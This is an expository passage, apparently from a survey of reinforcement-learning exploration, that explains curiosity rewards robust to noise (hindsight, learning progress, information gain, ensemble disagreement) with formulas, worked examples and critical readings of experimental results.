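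This protection has limits. As the grid maze with movable blocks showed, BYOL-Explore can still get stuck on an action that covers its view with random pixels. Jarrett and colleagues note that an encoder can easily ignore noise that has its own part of the screen or does not persist over time. They therefore added noise to the game picture and let the noise in each pixel drift randomly from frame to frame, with larger steps after some actions than others. The current noise then helps predict the next noise, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. BYOL-Explore did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge with this noise. Guo and colleagues themselves say the agent was not designed to handle the randomness of sticky actions.

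### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Curiosity in Hindsight removes noise from the reward without estimating how much there is. In Jarrett and colleagues' dice example, the player can't predict the loss but can explain it afterward by inferring what the die might have shown. The method therefore rewards only what the model still can't explain once it has this kind of hindsight information.

Any random environment can take the form

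$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1})$$

where $f$ is a fixed rule and the latent variable $z_{t+1}$ contains all the randomness, independently of the state and the action. In the dice game, $z$ is the number on the die. The agent doesn't observe $z$, so two networks learn a substitute. After each transition, a generator looks at the old state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers, the hindsight vector. A reconstructor then tries to reproduce the outcome from the old state, the action and this vector. Its squared error is the reconstruction loss.

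This loss alone would not work, because the generator could copy the entire outcome into the hindsight vector. The reconstructor would then be right even in a room the agent had never seen, and the reward would vanish before the agent had explored anything. A second term, the invariance loss, therefore penalizes any connection between the hindsight vector and the state and action. With this term, the reward for a transition is

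$$r_t^{i} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\big\|x_{t+1}-f(x_t,a_t,z_{t+1})\big\|^2 + \log\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})}$$

Here λ sets the balance between the two terms, and $f$ and $z$ are now the learned versions. Suppose the player bets on six half the time and on "even" the other half. If $z$ just copies the result, it is "lost" five times in six after a bet on six but only half the time after a bet on "even". Because $z$ then depends on the bet, the second term adds an average penalty of about 0.09 bits. The generator can avoid this penalty by drawing a random number that fits the result. After a loss, that means one to five if the bet was on six, or one, three or five if it was on "even". All six numbers are then equally likely after either bet, and the reconstructor can still determine whether the player won.

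The same penalty keeps predictable information out of the vector. If a door always leads to the same room, a copy of that room in $z$ would depend on which door the agent opened, and the penalty discourages that dependence. The reconstructor therefore has to learn what is behind each door from the state and action, and the agent earns a reward until it has. Without the reconstruction loss, the networks would never learn to reconstruct outcomes, and the errors would never shrink.

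Jarrett and colleagues prove that for a small enough λ, the expected reward is at least the divergence between the true and learned dynamics. If the networks can represent the true dynamics and training finds the best solution, the reward falls to zero even in a random environment. In practice, another network estimates the invariance term by learning to match hindsight vectors to the states and actions they came from. This term stayed close to zero in the experiments, so almost all of the agent's reward came from reconstruction errors.

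Jarrett and colleagues added the method to BYOL-Explore and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. In the grid maze with four movable blocks, BYOL-Hindsight reached all four markers with every kind of noise, though it took slightly longer to adapt when random pixels covered the view at random times. Random network distillation also explored the whole maze when the blocks moved randomly, but it did worse with random pixels, particularly when the agent's own action triggered them.

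In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no access to points, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, both explored equally well, so the hindsight vector did not reduce exploration in a nearly deterministic game. Sticky actions still reduced the number of rooms BYOL-Hindsight found by about 25% and its average score by about 75%. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this partly to the game being harder to play when the controls are unreliable, which no change to the reward can fix.

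The hindsight agent also scored far higher in Bank Heist, where the randomly placed banks had trapped other curious agents, and did better in most of the ten hardest exploration games with sticky actions. Those ten games had one run each, compared with three for the other tests, so their individual results are weaker evidence.

*A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) proposes a reward with some of the same components. An encoder compresses the features of the next observation, together with the action, into a short random code, and a decoder reconstructs the features from the code and the action. The reward is the reconstruction error. Unlike the reconstructor in Curiosity in Hindsight, the decoder doesn't receive the previous state, so the reward measures how well the agent knows the observation rather than how well it understands the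 change between states.

### Mistaking the learnable for noise

An agent that labels something learnable as noise will stop exploring it. Aleatoric mapping agents can easily make this mistake, because the variance output learns from all of the model's current errors, including those that come from too little training. Suppose a screen switches between a brightness of 0 and 10 by a complicated rule, and the network needs a thousand examples to discover it. After a hundred examples, it may still predict 5 every time, with a learned variance of 25. The reward is then zero, as it would be for a random screen, and the agent may leave before it has seen enough to learn the rule.

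Underestimates of the noise are easier to correct than overestimates. If the network underestimates the noise, the agent keeps returning and collects the data that raise the estimate, whereas an overestimate keeps the agent away from data that would lower it, so the error may never be corrected. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that variance estimates can be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, which are the ones an exploring agent needs to judge. They think the randomness in the agent's actions partly makes up for misleading rewards, since it brings the agent back to places it would otherwise avoid.

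In Curiosity in Hindsight, the same mistake happens when predictable information leaks into the hindsight vector. To check for leaks, Jarrett and colleagues trained extra networks to predict the next features in Montezuma's Revenge. Predictions from the hindsight vector alone were worse than those from the state and action, which suggests that the invariance loss kept out much, but not all, of the predictable information. They note that even a small leak could matter, because the room number determines most of the picture. In the version without sticky actions, agents trained on curiosity alone explored less when a setting discouraged leaks less strongly.

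Errors from a model that is too weak create a similar difficulty. Jarrett and colleagues expect the hindsight vector to absorb some of them, which would free an agent stuck on an object its model can't represent. But the agent would then have no reason to return to the object, even if a better model could learn how it works.

Since then, researchers have tried to estimate the noise more quickly. Bhaskara and Wang derive their 2026 method from a reward for the total improvement of the model on everything the agent has visited. If we add up this reward over all of training without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel. Each visit contributes only

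$$e_{\text{at the visit}} - e_{\text{at the end of training}}$$

where $e$ is the model's error on that transition. The agent doesn't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After the model has trained on an observation, the critic learns to predict the error that remains. Bhaskara and Wang expected this to be easier than predicting the observation itself, because the critic only has to learn how hard each transition is to predict.

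On their half-random grid, the critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after about 400 of the 35,000 steps. Each cell showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels, for which a model that always predicts grey has an error of 7.07. The agent rewarded with plain prediction error ended with an error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, so its model had learned almost nothing about them. The agent with the critic reached 1.86, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random and 1.74 for one that was given the true noise level. The advantage over random movement is modest, but the grid has no walls, so a random agent can move around it easily.

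The critic also mistook learnable patterns for noise at first. Its noise estimates for the predictable cells rose during roughly the first 500 steps, because the model was still making large errors there, and fell only as the model improved. Recovery was probably easy on this grid because neighbouring cells had related patterns, so a visit to one could improve the predictions for others. Visits elsewhere would not improve the predictions for an isolated room with its own rules.

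Subtracting noise also creates a problem when the route to something learnable is itself noisy. If the agent pays a penalty for unpredictability, it may avoid a flickering corridor that leads to unexplored rooms. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) addresses this with the reward

$$r = V_{\text{epi}} - \lambda\log\left(1+\frac{\max(0,\;V_{\text{ale}}-\alpha\,\tilde V_{\text{epi}})}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

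Here $V_{\text{epi}}$ estimates what the agent can still learn from an action, $V_{\text{ale}}$ measures the noise, and $\tilde V_{\text{epi}}$ estimates how much there is to learn within the next few steps. The constants λ, α and $\sigma_0^2$ set the scales. With all three at 1 and a noise level of 10, an action that leads nowhere new incurs a penalty of log 11, or about 2.4. If the look-ahead value $\tilde V_{\text{epi}}$ is 12, the penalty disappears and the agent can cross the corridor. But if the agent wrongly classifies the rooms beyond as noise too, the look-ahead value stays low and the penalty remains.

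## Rewarding learning progress instead of error

Learning progress is the improvement of a model's predictions over time. An agent rewarded for it should eventually stop seeking out both what it has mastered and what it can't learn, such as random outcomes, because neither brings lasting improvement. The agent also doesn't have to estimate how much noise there is, as it would if it subtracted noise from its reward.

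### The 1991 reward

Suppose an agent can watch a clock it already understands, a toy whose workings it can learn, and a screen showing static. Its average prediction error might develop like this (the numbers are invented):

| Visits | Clock | Toy | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 300 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error leaves the toy after about 70 visits, when its error on the toy drops below 25, and then watches the static. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives a total reward of 20 from its first hundred visits to the toy, 10 from the next hundred and 5 from the hundred after that. It receives no reward from the clock or the static.

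The total progress reward from one source is also limited, because the improvements add up to the initial error minus the final error. The toy can never yield more than 40. The earlier 64-channel television, where average surprisal fell from 6.88 to 6 bits per press, yields only 0.88 bits in total.

Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991 to correct the flaw in his own earlier design. He added a "confidence module", a second network that receives the same input as the world model and learns to predict the size of the model's error. After each action, the world model trains on the outcome and the confidence module trains on the model's error. If $c$ is the error that the module expected before this training and $c'$ is the error it expects for the same input afterwards, the intrinsic reward is

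$$r^i = c - c'$$

When the model improves, the expected error falls and the reward is positive. On static, chance outcomes move the estimated error up and down, but the average change is zero once the module has learned how large the errors usually are. The reward also favours easy material over hard, since errors fall faster on easy material.

In Schmidhuber's experiment, the agent explored a two-dimensional world with 100 states that responded to its actions partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed responses fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where its model could still improve. Schmidhuber compared the agent only with random search, not with an agent rewarded for error, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress instead of error. In *Driven by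 Compression Progress* (2008), he generalized the idea to a reward for finding shorter descriptions of past observations.

### Tracking progress by region

An agent can appear to make progress by changing what it does. Suppose a robot's prediction error is 10 when it follows a moving person and 2 when it grips a block. If it compares each error with the previous one, switching from the person to the block looks like an improvement of 8. Switching back brings an equal penalty, but Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warn that the reward for such a switch can exceed the reward for getting better at either activity. They expected a robot with this reward to behave erratically and focus on switching.

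The robot should instead compare its errors in similar situations. But it starts with only a stream of sensor readings and motor settings, and nobody tells it that gripping and following are different activities. The system that Oudeyer and colleagues built, called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore forms its own categories:

1. All of the robot's experience starts out in one region. Each example consists of the sensor readings, the motor settings and the sensor readings that followed.
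2. When a region contains too many examples (about 250), the algorithm divides it at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the cut that leaves the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, which trains only on that region's examples, and its own list of past errors. New regions inherit the list of the region they came from.
4. The robot considers several possible actions, looks up the region each one belongs to, and chooses the action with the highest expected progress.

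Progress in a region is the drop in its smoothed error:

$$\text{progress} = \bar e_{\,15\text{ visits ago}} - \bar e_{\,\text{now}}$$

Each $\bar e$ is an average of about 25 errors. Oudeyer and colleagues added this smoothing because comparing errors before and after a single experience, as in Schmidhuber's design, is sensitive to chance. The single-experience comparison also fails with predictors that memorize each example immediately. If such a predictor is trained and then tested on the same frame of static, its error drops to zero, and the algorithm counts the memorized noise as progress.

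In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues placed a physical robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate, using movements such as biting and bashing. The robot first spent its time on things that were easy to learn, then gradually moved on to harder ones, and it avoided situations in which it could learn nothing. The researchers emphasize that nobody designed this sequence by hand. The robot maximized only the learning progress it expected from its next action. This made its behaviour easier to interpret, but it also meant the robot could not plan a path through familiar situations to reach something new.

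### Progress against an older model

Regions are hard to form from camera images, because a cut at one brightness value of one pixel seldom separates two activities. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, instead compare the current model with an older version of itself. Their reward, γ-Progress, is the difference between the two versions' errors on the same data:

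$$r^i = L(\theta_{\text{old}}) - L(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

The older weights are a moving average, updated by $\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$. The γ in this update sets how far back the comparison reaches and is unrelated to the discount factor. The algorithm needs only one extra set of weights, regardless of γ. Because both versions predict the same frame, an unusually bright or dark frame of static affects both errors equally. Once both versions predict a flat grey, the reward is exactly zero on every frame.

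Kim and colleagues tested the reward in a simulated room with an agent that was fixed at the centre and could only stay still or turn by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees to either side. Each quarter of the room contained a different behaviour, performed by one or two plain spheres, and the agent could see at most one behaviour at a time. Some spheres stood still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others chased each other or played peekaboo with the agent, hiding when it stared at them and coming out when it looked away. In one behaviour, a sphere moved at random while a second copied its path after a delay, so only the second sphere's path could be fully predicted from the past.

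With γ-Progress, the agent attended to complex behaviours it could learn and built a significantly better world model than with random network distillation or ensemble disagreement. However, the random sphere was a fairly mild test, because its motion did not depend on whether the agent watched it, and the agent could turn away.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues replaced the older copy of the model with a network that predicts how large the previous model's error would have been. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring or LPM, was one of those in the MountainCar comparison mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

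1. A forward model predicts the next observation. The algorithm computes $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. It stores the observation, the action and $\varepsilon$ in a queue of fixed length, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments. The intrinsic reward stays at zero until the queue is full.
3. At regular intervals, the forward model trains on past transitions. A second network, the error model $g$, trains on the queue and learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from the observation and the action. The queue contains only errors from before the update.
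4. Until the next update, the agent's reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one:

$$r_t^i = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. Halving the error gives a reward of about 0.69, whether the error falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.02 to 0.01. An agent in a predictable room can therefore keep getting rewards for a while as its predictions improve from good to nearly perfect. With static, the noise keeps the error from falling that far.

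The reward for noise is zero only on average. For example, the pixel from the previous section is dark in nine frames out of ten and flashes at 10 in the other. A trained model predicts 1, so its squared errors are 1 and 81, with logarithms of 0 and about 4.39. The error model learns the average logarithm, 0.44, so a dark frame earns a reward of 0.44 and a flash earns −3.95. The direct comparison that Kim and colleagues use would give zero for both, so the error model makes the reward fluctuate more in this case.

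Hou and colleagues justify the error model with two theorems. They assume that prediction errors follow a bell curve and that the data favour one set of weights over another only through the mean squared error. The first theorem relates the reward to information gain, which measures how far the data change the agent's beliefs about the model's weights:

$$r^i \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\text{IG}$$

The constant $c$ is positive. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The inequality guarantees only a minimum reward. A larger information gain raises that minimum but not necessarily the reward itself, although Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. The theorem also averages the old error over many possible models, whereas the algorithm averages the recorded errors of the models it actually had.

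According to the second theorem, this average is necessary because a comparison with a single older model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. But the proof works only if an older model fits the data better than the newly trained one. That cannot happen if training has found the best fit, which Hou and colleagues assume in practice for the first theorem. The support for LPM therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

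One of these used a three-room maze with 2,176 states and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels, and in another, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most states in both, 1,434 with the pixels and 1,340 with the photographs. In the clean maze, a method called EDT visited the most, 1,276, and LPM's reported average implies that it visited about 1,269. EDT rewards observations many steps away from earlier ones in the episode, much like the reachability bonus. The noise is unlikely to have helped LPM explore, so its higher coverage in the noisy mazes suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

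In the MountainCar test, Hou and colleagues recorded how much of the state space each agent covered, with and without the action that produced random observations:

| Reward | Clean | With noise action |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's performance the least, but LPM ranked only fifth of seven methods in the clean version. Its lead over ensemble disagreement is also well within the variation between its five runs.

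Hou and colleagues then added noise to three Atari games by showing a random photograph when the agent chose an idle action. LPM had the best score in four of the six versions, three clean and three noisy. The noise reduced its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left its score in Ms. Pac-Man almost unchanged. The best method in the clean version of Space Invaders lost its entire score when the noise was available. In Montezuma's Revenge, the LPM agent's intrinsic reward faded until the agent entered an unfamiliar area after about 20 million steps. The reward then rose sharply, and the agent began to score points. Random network distillation needed 50 million steps to begin scoring.

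### Gradient-Momentum Coupling

A model can learn without its predictions improving. Neural networks sometimes go through a long plateau before their errors suddenly drop, and errors can rise before they fall. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) object that a reward for falling error would treat the plateau as no learning and the rise as unlearning. They instead measure what happens to the network's weights. Schmidhuber briefly suggested a similar reward in 1991, based on predicted changes in the model's weights.

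During training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and strength with which it pushes each weight. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. When examples keep pushing a weight in the same direction, its momentum grows, whereas random pushes tend to cancel. Gradient-Momentum Coupling, or GMC, rewards an example for affecting weights that are already changing steadily:

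$$r^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{g_j\,m_j}{s_j}\right|$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $g_j$ is the example's gradient for weight $j$, and $m_j$ is the momentum from earlier examples. The scale $s_j$ is normally the running average of the squared gradient, with a lower limit that depends on the size of the weight. Without this scaling, weights with unusually large gradients would dominate the sum. Because of the absolute value, an example also counts if it pushes against the current direction of change.

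Suppose a single weight directly sets the predicted brightness of a pixel. If the true brightness is 8 and the prediction is still near 2, every example pushes the weight up with a strength of about 6, so the momentum approaches 6. The score is then 6 × 6/36 = 1. If the pixel is 0 or 10 at random and the prediction is 5, each example pushes the weight up or down with a strength of 5. With the averaging used in the paper, the momentum is typically around 0.1, so the score is about 5 × 0.1/25 = 0.02.

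Blad and colleagues first tested GMC on image classification. At each step, the agent chose one of four groups of images, and a classifier trained on an image from that group. In one condition, the label was a fresh random draw from one, two, three or four classes, depending on the group. An agent rewarded for the classifier's error strongly favoured the noisiest group. On small colour photographs, the classifier's average loss over training was 23% higher than when groups were chosen at random. The GMC agent divided its time almost evenly between the groups, and the loss was only 1% lower than with random choice. GMC removed the attraction to noise but did not make the agent avoid it. After the classifier had mastered the noise-free group, the agent chose that group slightly less often than the others.

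In another condition, each image kept one arbitrary label, which the classifier could memorize. The GMC agent began with the groups whose errors were falling fastest. In one arrangement, it visited a group briefly, left when progress slowed, and returned around the 35th pass through the data, when the classifier had little left to learn from the other groups. But this ordering did not make learning faster than choosing groups at random did.

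The results were better in MultiRoom, a set of grid mazes where the agent crosses a chain of rooms with closed doors and earns a reward only at the goal. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so turning reveals things it could not have predicted from its previous view. Turning therefore works like a television with a channel button, and the intrinsic curiosity module fails to filter it out for the same reason.

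Blad and colleagues kept the curiosity module but replaced its error-based reward with GMC. Across 50 runs per maze, GMC's advantage grew with the number of rooms. With six rooms, the agent with the original module spent the great majority of its steps turning and did barely better than an agent with no bonus, while the agent with GMC solved the maze. These experiments did not test learning during a plateau, the case that motivated the method. GMC ranked the groups of images in the same order as a simple measure of falling error did. It could also miss the early part of a difficult task, when gradients do not yet point in a consistent direction.

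### Noise, delay and forgetting

Progress is a small difference between two noisy quantities. If the errors on a random source have a standard deviation of σ, the progress estimate used by Oudeyer and colleagues has a standard deviation of about 0.2σ, even though the true progress is zero. These fluctuations can hide slow learning, and a chance run of small errors can look like learning. Blad and colleagues saw this problem when they rewarded an agent for the change in each group's average loss. The agent's choices oscillated, and on the colour photographs with fixed labels its loss over training was 14% higher than with random choice.

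Longer averages reduce the noise but make the reward respond later. With averages of 25 errors taken 15 visits apart, the agent keeps earning rewards for up to about 40 visits after its model has stopped improving. A delay at the start of learning is more serious because the agent, like an aleatoric mapping agent, may leave a screen that follows a complicated rule before its model has been trained on enough examples to improve. An agent rewarded for error would stay and learn the rule.

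Forgetting removes the limit on the total reward. Suppose one network models two rooms, and learning about either room overwrites what it had learned about the other. Each visit reduces the error in the current room from 10 to 2, while the error in the other room rises from 2 to 10. The agent receives no penalty for this rise because it isn't in the other room to observe it. It can therefore relearn what it has forgotten and earn a reward of 8 every time it changes rooms, forever. This can happen even if nothing in the environment is random or new.

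Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to prevent forgetting. The stored transitions in LPM should also help, because the model keeps training on old experience. Measuring improvement on everything the agent has seen would be a more thorough solution, since the gain in one room and the loss in the other would cancel out. But this requires testing the model on a large amount of past data after every update.

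*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that worsening predictions should count as progress too. This makes sense if the environment can change, since rising errors are then a sign that the agent has something to relearn. However, taking absolute values also turns random fluctuations into a permanent reward. With the estimate above, a purely random source would yield about 0.17σ per visit on average, compared with zero for the signed version. The agent would again have a reason to watch noise, though a weaker one.

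Learning progress also need not be useful. Blad and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish memorizing arbitrary labels from learning something that helps with the task. An agent that can keep producing new patterns to memorize could earn progress rewards indefinitely.

### Evidence from people

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied how 382 people chose what to learn. Participants guessed which foods cartoon monsters liked and found out after each guess whether they were right. The food preferences of three monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and those of a fourth were random. After some practice, participants could choose freely among the families for 250 guesses.

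The researchers modelled these choices using each person's recent success rate and learning progress, defined as the change in success between the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses on a family. A model with both measures fitted better than a model with either one alone for more than 70% of people. Among participants whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families where they often failed. This is a correlation, so better learners may have had more progress to follow. The researchers told half of the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. This led them to spend 37% of their guesses on the random family, which could not be learned, compared with 23% for the other participants.

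*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people also returned to random events. The 57 participants moved through a network of images by clicking on discs and had to reach a goal image five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network was arranged so that each participant would practically always reach the same one. In a side branch of 50 images, the discs led from one image to another at random. Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs kept searching for a better one, and their searches were no shorter in the last round than in the second. Even some who had found the 4-franc goal kept visiting the random images, although they had nothing more to gain.

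A model that rewards seeing rare images explained these choices better than models that reward surprise or information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues put learning progress in the same class as information gain, because both fade with experience. Their result therefore seems to conflict with that of Ten and colleagues, but the two tasks gave people different feedback. In the monster game, people found out after every guess whether they were right, so they could easily notice when they had stopped improving. In the image network, people were looking for money and got no feedback showing that the random branch would never lead to a better goal.

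## Rewarding information gain about the world

Information gain measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. Unlike learning progress, which can be measured only after an experience, it can be estimated in advance. An agent that assigns probabilities to several theories of its world can calculate, for each action, how much the next observation would shift those probabilities on average. Once the agent is certain that a television shows random static, another frame would not shift any of them, so the agent expects no reward for watching.

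### What a coin flip can teach

Let θ be something the agent doesn't know about its world, and let $x$ be its next observation. The expected information gain is the mutual information between the two:

$$I(x;\theta) = H(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(x\mid\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's own prediction, which averages over every value of θ it considers possible. The second is the entropy that would remain, on average, if someone told the agent the true θ. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, describe this as total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves the epistemic part. The same quantity is the average divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones:

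$$I(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The two forms agree because, by Bayes' rule, $p(\theta\mid x)/p(\theta)$ equals $p(x\mid\theta)/p(x)$.

Suppose θ is the probability that a coin lands heads, and the agent starts with a uniform prior, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It gives heads a probability of one half, and $H(x)$ is 1 bit. If the agent knew θ, the entropy of the flip would be 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a two-headed one. The average over all possible coins is

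$$\int_0^1 \big[-\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The first flip therefore yields 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the coin's bias. If the coin is in fact fair, and heads and tails have come up equally often so far, the next flip is worth the following:

| Flips so far | Surprisal of the next flip | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
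| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

The information gain from each flip is roughly inversely proportional to the number of flips so far. Before the first flip, the agent can expect to learn about 9.4 bits in total from a million flips, whereas a million flips of a fair coin produce about a million bits of surprisal. An agent that already knew the coin was fair would gain no information from any flip.

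### From planning experiments to curious agents

Information gain comes from statistics, where Lindley used it in 1956 to measure how much information an experiment provides (recounted in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018). Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, turned it into a reward to help an agent learn the statistics of partly random worlds as fast as possible. Their agent treated action sequences as experiments and chose those with the highest expected information gain. In some of these worlds, it explored much faster than an agent that acted at random.

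In 2005, Itti and Baldi defined surprise as the divergence between new and old beliefs, now often called Bayesian surprise. It applies to a single observation that has already happened, while expected information gain averages over observations that might happen. According to Shyam and colleagues, Itti and Baldi found a strong correlation between Bayesian surprise and human attention. Bayesian surprise differs sharply from surprisal. A particular frame of static has huge surprisal because it is extremely improbable, but it produces almost no Bayesian surprise in someone who already expects static.

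The Bayesian surprises along a single sequence of observations need not sum to the overall change in the agent's beliefs. If an agent starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, a head followed by a tail gives it 0.28 and then 0.38 bits, or 0.66 in total, but its final beliefs diverge from its original ones by only 0.18 bits. Two heads give 0.28 and then 0.10 bits, or 0.38 in total, but a final divergence of 0.62 bits. Averaged over all possible results of the two flips, the total and the final divergence are both 0.48 bits. Shyam and colleagues credit a 2011 paper by Sun and others with proving that information gain is additive in expectation, which justifies using it as a reward at each step.

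The early experiments used small worlds with states that a program could list. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, adapted the reward to simulated robots with continuous movements. Their forward model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a bell curve for each weight instead of a single value. The width of the curve shows how uncertain the network is about that weight. Updating these beliefs exactly would take far too much computation, so VIME approximates the update:

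1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores the transition.
2. The algorithm calculates how far one training step on this transition would shift the bell curves.
3. It measures the divergence between the shifted curves and the old ones. If only the centre of a curve moves, by Δμ, and the curve has standard deviation σ, that weight contributes $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta\mu/\sigma)^2$.
4. It divides the total by the median divergence from recent attempts at the task and adds the result, suitably scaled, to the extrinsic reward.

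Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks that gave a reward only for success, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never did, and agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly. In a harder task, a two-link swimming robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, and with VIME it learned coordinated movements before receiving any reward.

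None of these tests included a noisy TV, and the division in the last step could cause trouble with one. If the agent spent all its time in front of a television, the true information gain from each frame would shrink towards zero as the agent learned, but the recent median would shrink too, so the gain divided by the median would stay near 1. The agent could still leave for a corridor with more to learn, because the division preserves the ranking of different places, but the reward for watching the television would no longer be guaranteed to fall to almost nothing.

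### Disagreement between models

A group of ordinary networks can stand in for a Bayesian one. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models from different random starting weights, each on its own random resample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r^i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|f_k(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\big\|^2$$

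Here $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $K$ is the number of models. The formula does not use the next observation, so the agent can compute the reward before it acts.

If a pixel shows 0 or 10 at random, each model learns to predict roughly the average of the frames in its own sample. After $n$ frames, the variance of these averages across models is about $25/n$, which is 0.25 after a hundred frames and 0.0025 after ten thousand. The prediction error stays at 25. Pathak and colleagues expected the reward to fade in the same way for objects that are merely too hard to predict. Their example is a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, because the keys' movements follow the laws of physics but are extremely difficult to model in detail.

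"Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement" tested disagreement between models' predictions as a curiosity bonus on handwritten digits, in a task much like the one later used for aleatoric mapping agents. Disagreement fell to nearly zero for both the predictable and the random digits, while prediction error stayed higher for the random ones. In a version of the maze with a television and a channel button, agents received a reward for reaching the goal as well as their curiosity bonus. Disagreement worked better than prediction error with the television and about equally well without it. It also worked better than prediction error in Atari games with sticky actions.

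On a physical robot arm, the disagreement policy touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The two trained policies also learned differently. The disagreement policy followed the gradient of its reward directly, which the reward's formula makes possible, while the prediction-error policy used slower trial-and-error learning. The difference in rewards therefore may not explain the whole gap between them.

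Variance is also not quite the same as information gain. Suppose frames scatter around an unknown average with variance $\sigma^2$, and the agent's beliefs about that average have variance $s^2$. If both follow bell curves, the next frame yields

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ bits}$$

Suppose an agent has watched two screens for a hundred frames each, one with a noise variance of 25 and the other with 0.25. The disagreement is about 0.25 for the first and 0.0025 for the second, so the agent gets a hundred times more reward for watching the noisier screen. The information gain is about 0.007 bits for both, because $s^2$ is a hundredth of $\sigma^2$ in each case. Rewarding disagreement alone therefore makes noise more attractive than it should be until the models have been trained on a great deal of it.

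Shyam and colleagues' method, MAX, comes closer to the definition. Each model in its ensemble predicts a full set of probabilities $p_i$ for the next state, and the value of an action is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$u(s,a) = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

If one of two models assigns probability 1 to a door leading to the kitchen and the other assigns probability 1 to it leading to the cellar, the reward for opening the door is 1 bit. If both models give the two rooms equal probability, the reward is zero, because both predict that the outcome is random.

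MAX also plans ahead. Most curious agents have to come across something new by chance before their reward leads them to explore further, and Shyam and colleagues call such agents reactive. MAX uses its own models to simulate sequences of actions, then heads for places where the models disagree. In a chain of 50 states where the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped in about half the states, MAX tried every possible move within about 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes.

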